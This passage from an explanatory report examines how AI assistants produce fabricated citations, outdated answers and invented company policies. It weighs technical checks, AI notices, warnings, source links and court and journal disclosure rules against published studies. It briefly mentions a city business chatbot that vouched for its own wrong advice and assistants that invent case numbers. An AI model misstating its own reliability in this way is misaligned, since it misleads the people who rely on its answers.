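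The employee should receive the conversation, the text the assistant retrieved, and access to the current policy. Otherwise the employee may read the same outdated page and repeat the error. The company's software, not the language model, should create the case number, because a customer could wait on an invented one, as Daniel Fisk Bennett did with Facebook.

### Which check for which error

| Error | Check | Measured effect | What it misses |
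|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Look it up in a catalogue or case-law database, then have a person review the flags | The *CiteAudit* pipeline caught 95% of faulty references and flagged 5% of good ones | Invented works that already have a catalogue entry |
| Corrupted citation | Replace the details with the publisher's record | Fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3% for Rao and Callison-Burch | Works missing from the databases, and most entries that describe the wrong paper |
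| Unsupported citation | Compare each claim with the cited passage, using a support-checker or a person | The checker in *GANDR* caught 87.5% of faulty legal claims | Claims that the software fails to extract, and many borderline cases |
| False quotation | Search the source for the exact words | 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed this check in the test by Zhang and colleagues | Genuine quotations that don't support the claim |
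| Outdated answer | Record when each document applies and what replaced it | With a complete record, judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 errors for Shah and colleagues | Replacements that nobody recorded: with these gaps, judges caught between 0 and 9 of 24 |
| Invented company policy | Require a supporting quotation, and otherwise abstain or hand over to staff | The best model in the test by Zhang and colleagues fully supported 78.3% of its claims, though on medical guidelines | Old policies that the assistant quotes accurately |

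## Do disclosure rules and warnings prevent harm?

Technical checks try to stop a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. Disclosure gives people information about the answer, or about how somebody produced it, and leaves them to act on it. The word covers four different practices:

| Disclosure | Example | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **AI notice** | "You are chatting with Northwick's AI assistant" | Dana mistakes the assistant for an employee |
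| **Error warning** | "Answers may be wrong" | Dana buys a bike because of an answer she hasn't checked |
| **Sources and dates** | A link to the warranty page, marked "valid from 1 March 2026" | Dana relies on an old rule, or on a page that doesn't support the answer |
| **Statement of AI use** | A lawyer's note that ChatGPT helped to draft a brief | A judge or opponent trusts citations that nobody has looked up |

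Most of the new laws on chatbots require them to disclose that they are AI, but this notice contains no information about the accuracy of their answers. Northwick's assistant could introduce itself as an AI and still wrongly tell Dana that she has a three-year warranty.

### What EU law requires

The current text of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

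The AI notice duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Within Article 50, it delayed only the duty to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, giving systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. All of Article 50 now applies.

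In guidelines approved in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that the notice is meant to prevent overreliance and help people judge how far to trust an assistant. But a provider can comply fully by telling people that they are not talking to a human, without mentioning errors, sources or cutoff dates.

The guidelines are stricter about where the notice appears. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. Customer-service chatbots normally need a notice, because customers may think a person is replying. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in legal assistance, health advice and complaints handling. It also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a message that appears everywhere.

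Whether Northwick must disclose its use of AI depends on who sends the answer. If an employee properly reviews the assistant's draft and sends it to Dana, the company doesn't have to mention AI, so she could receive the same wrong warranty information without a label.

Article 50 also covers AI-written text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The organisation must disclose the AI's role unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A European consultancy report might therefore be exempt if its reviewers had read it but missed its invented references.

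### What American states require

The United States has no general federal law on chatbot notices, and state laws vary. The law firm Wiley compares them in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. Since September 2025, Maine has required a notice if a reasonable consumer could think they are talking to a person. Utah generally requires a business to disclose a chatbot only when a customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. But in some higher-risk conversations, such as those about financial, legal or health services, the business must give a prominent notice without being asked.

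Another group of laws covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship. New York's has been in force since November 2025 and Connecticut's since October 2026, and Washington's takes effect in January 2027. All three require a notice at the start of a conversation and a reminder every three hours. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, most such laws exempt customer-service tools, so they wouldn't apply to Northwick.

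In May 2026 Colorado repealed its broad AI Act and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The duties it dropped include the general chatbot notice, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). The new law is due to start in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

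A New York bill would require anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its output may be inaccurate. The legislature passed it on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, and it would take effect 90 days after becoming law. As of 31 July, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it, according to Entertainment Partners' *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that she has until the end of the year to decide on the state's 2026 AI bills.

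The bill might change little for the best-known assistants, which already carry such warnings. In 2025, ChatGPT displayed "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." under its text box, and Claude and Gemini showed similar lines. The bill would matter more for companies like Northwick, whose own chatbots may have no warning.

None of those lines mentioned outdated answers. Developers published cutoff dates mostly in technical documentation, which a customer or a student is unlikely to read. Anthropic's documentation gave two dates for each model, one for the end of its training data and an earlier one up to which its knowledge was most reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4, these were March and January 2025. Two dates are more informative than one, but a user still can't work out from them whether a particular tax rule has changed.

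### Do warnings make people more careful?

One weakness of a general warning is that it appears beside every answer, right or wrong. Suppose an assistant gives Dana 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. If she takes the warning seriously, she has to check all 100. If the assistant marked 20 answers as uncertain, and 7 of those were wrong, she could find 7 errors by checking only those 20. Checking 20 answers at random would find about two.

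Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a general disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities in pictures. Each participant answered alone, saw a model's advice, and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw advice with the uncertain parts highlighted or the final answer left out. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and a person who trusts all advice a little less will also reject some correct answers.

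More specific wording may work better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. They relied less on wrong answers, though some still followed them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

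This is encouraging for invented details, because models are often less certain when they make something up. It is less encouraging for outdated answers, because Elbadry and colleagues found that models can be as certain of a former office-holder as of the current one. An assistant that hedges only when its confidence is low would therefore present many outdated facts without a hedge. The assistant's answers also must not contradict the warning, as New York City's business chatbot did when it vouched for its own advice.

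Companies also have a legal reason to display warnings, even if the warnings change nobody's behaviour. Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

### How often do people open the sources?

Links to sources let a reader check a particular answer, which a general warning can't do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with help from a model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model. Participants relied less on the wrong answers when sources were included.

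The experiment paid people to answer questions correctly or at least to think about them, whereas someone searching at home can move on without doing either. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

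Part of that gap may come from the kinds of question that produce summaries, and people don't need to open a source for every simple fact. But a 1% click rate is still a serious problem for any safeguard that depends on people opening sources. If 1,000 people had seen the false AI Overview about the Munich publishers and behaved like Pew's participants, about ten would have opened one of its links, and they would have needed to notice that the page was about a different company.

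The mere presence of links may also reassure people who never open them, as the 2025 experiment with random citations suggests.

Less evidence supports showing dates than showing links. It is hard to find experiments that change only the visible date and measure whether people still follow the answer. Readers also have to interpret a date. From "Published in 2024", Dana can learn that Northwick's warranty page is old, but not that the shop has replaced it. Ahmed and colleagues found that an explicit end date helped large models far more than a document's date did. Their experiment tested only models, but the same could well be true of people, who would otherwise have to find the newer page themselves.

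### Declaring AI use or certifying citations in court

Some courts require anyone who files a document to declare whether they used AI. Others require them to vouch for the document, however they produced it. Until 2026, Florida had both kinds of rule because several of its judicial circuits had written their own.

On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026, No. SC2026-0673) replaced lower courts' requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy with one sentence in a statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a court can impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. In a separate order the same day, the Supreme Court barred Florida's lower courts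 from adding such requirements of their own.

The wording is stricter than the rule's older promise that a document has good grounds, because that promise covers only what the signer knows and believes. Under the new wording, a lawyer who honestly believed that an invented case was real would still have made a false representation, though the judge could consider the mistake when choosing a penalty.

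The new sentence clearly covers fabricated cases and wrong case names or page numbers. Whether it covers unsupported citations is less clear, since "accurately cited" could mean that the reference is correct or that the case supports the argument. It may not cover outdated law at all, because a lawyer can cite an overruled case such as *Chevron* with every detail right. In that case, a judge would probably have to rely on the older requirement of good grounds.

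New York chose a similar approach. Its Part 161 requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand the tool's limits and to keep fictitious authorities out of their filings (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). The model rule published with it states that their signature already certifies that a filing contains no false material statement of fact or frivolous argument (reproduced by LexBlog, 2026). According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), Illinois expressly permits AI in court proceedings, while the chief justice of Texas announced that the state's supreme court would discuss a complete ban.

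The best argument for requiring lawyers to declare AI use is that it helps judges and opponents decide which filings to check. A court with 50 briefs and time to check five could start with those declared as AI-written. Having to declare might also remind a lawyer to check the draft.

But a declaration of AI use is hard to define and easy to omit. Legal databases, search engines and word processors all contain AI, so a lawyer who read an AI summary while researching may not think of it as using AI. If most lawyers eventually declare AI use, the declaration will no longer help a judge choose which briefs to check. A lawyer who declared AI use and verified every case could also attract more suspicion than a careless one who declared nothing.

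Requiring lawyers to certify their citations avoids these problems because the rule applies whichever tool they used, and the opponent can check the certification by looking up the cases. It would also cover someone who copied a fake citation from another brief without using a chatbot. The main objection is that certification largely repeats what a signature already means. Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without looking up any of the cases, and an explicit certification might not have changed that. A clearer rule may help people without lawyers more, since many of them have probably never heard of the existing duty, but they would still need to know how to look up a case.

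Florida's supreme court called the local rules reasonable and gave uniformity as its reason for replacing them; it did not find that declarations had failed. There is no good evidence yet that its own rule has changed what people file. The number of cases in Charlotin's database was already falling before June, and many of the later decisions concern documents filed before the rule began. A useful test would be to check the citations in a random sample of Florida filings from before and after 15 June, and compare them with filings from a state that kept its rules unchanged.

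### What happened when journals asked authors to disclose

Academic journals have required declarations for longer than most courts have. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026.

By January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without disclosure. To estimate how much AI text the papers contained, He and Bu compared the adjectives in the papers' abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. This method works for large groups of papers but can't show whether AI wrote a particular one. The estimated amount of AI text rose at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, and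 the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about one in a thousand. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then their estimate of AI use was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

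Two-thirds of the papers with a statement came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had a policy, so there is little sign that the policies prompted the statements. The comparison is rough, because it covers only 76 papers and the journals vary greatly in size.

The study's title suggests a harsher verdict than its results support. Most of these policies were not meant to curb AI writing. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so more AI text doesn't mean that authors broke the rules. The low disclosure rate is a better measure of failure, but the search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections and would have missed statements in a cover letter or submission form. Some journals also exempt light editing, which the method can't distinguish from a paragraph that a model wrote from scratch.

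He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy. Some policies may have been only weeks old in January 2025, too recent to affect papers submitted months earlier, so the researchers accept that the policies may yet have an effect. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Authors may not disclose AI use because they don't know the rule or fear that editors will think less of their work. Alex Glynn, who tracks undisclosed AI text in journals, told Shelby Bradford of *The Scientist* that publishers should remove ambiguous exceptions such as the one for light editing. Glynn also wants faster retractions when a paper clearly contains improper AI use, but doesn't think the study makes a case for AI-detection software.

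He and Bu did not check references, so their results can't show whether authors who disclose AI use cite fewer invented papers. The small study by Bienz and colleagues comes closer to answering this. None of the 13 papers that cited untraceable titles carried the required declaration that AI had helped with the references, so the rule gave their readers no warning.

### Which disclosures have evidence behind them?

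Showing sources has the best experimental support for reducing reliance on wrong answers, followed by expressing uncertainty about particular answers. Both results come from short experiments with willing participants, and people's browsing habits suggest that links alone will reduce reliance much less in ordinary use. General warnings can make people more cautious, but there is little evidence that they help anyone recognise which answer is wrong. Telling people they are talking to an AI is worthwhile because they have a reasonable interest in knowing, but it should not be expected to stop assistants from giving false citations or outdated refund rules.

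Declarations of AI use have the weakest record because so few authors make them. Requiring certification of citations is more promising for courts, and journals could adopt the rule too, but it still needs to be tested. A false certification is easy to expose if somebody looks up the references.

For a shop, the most sensible design is probably to put the evidence in the answer instead of behind a link. Northwick's assistant could quote the rule with its start date: "Two years, for bikes bought since 1 March 2026." Dana could then compare the date with her receipt without opening another page. If she had bought her bike in January, she would see that the rule didn't apply to her.
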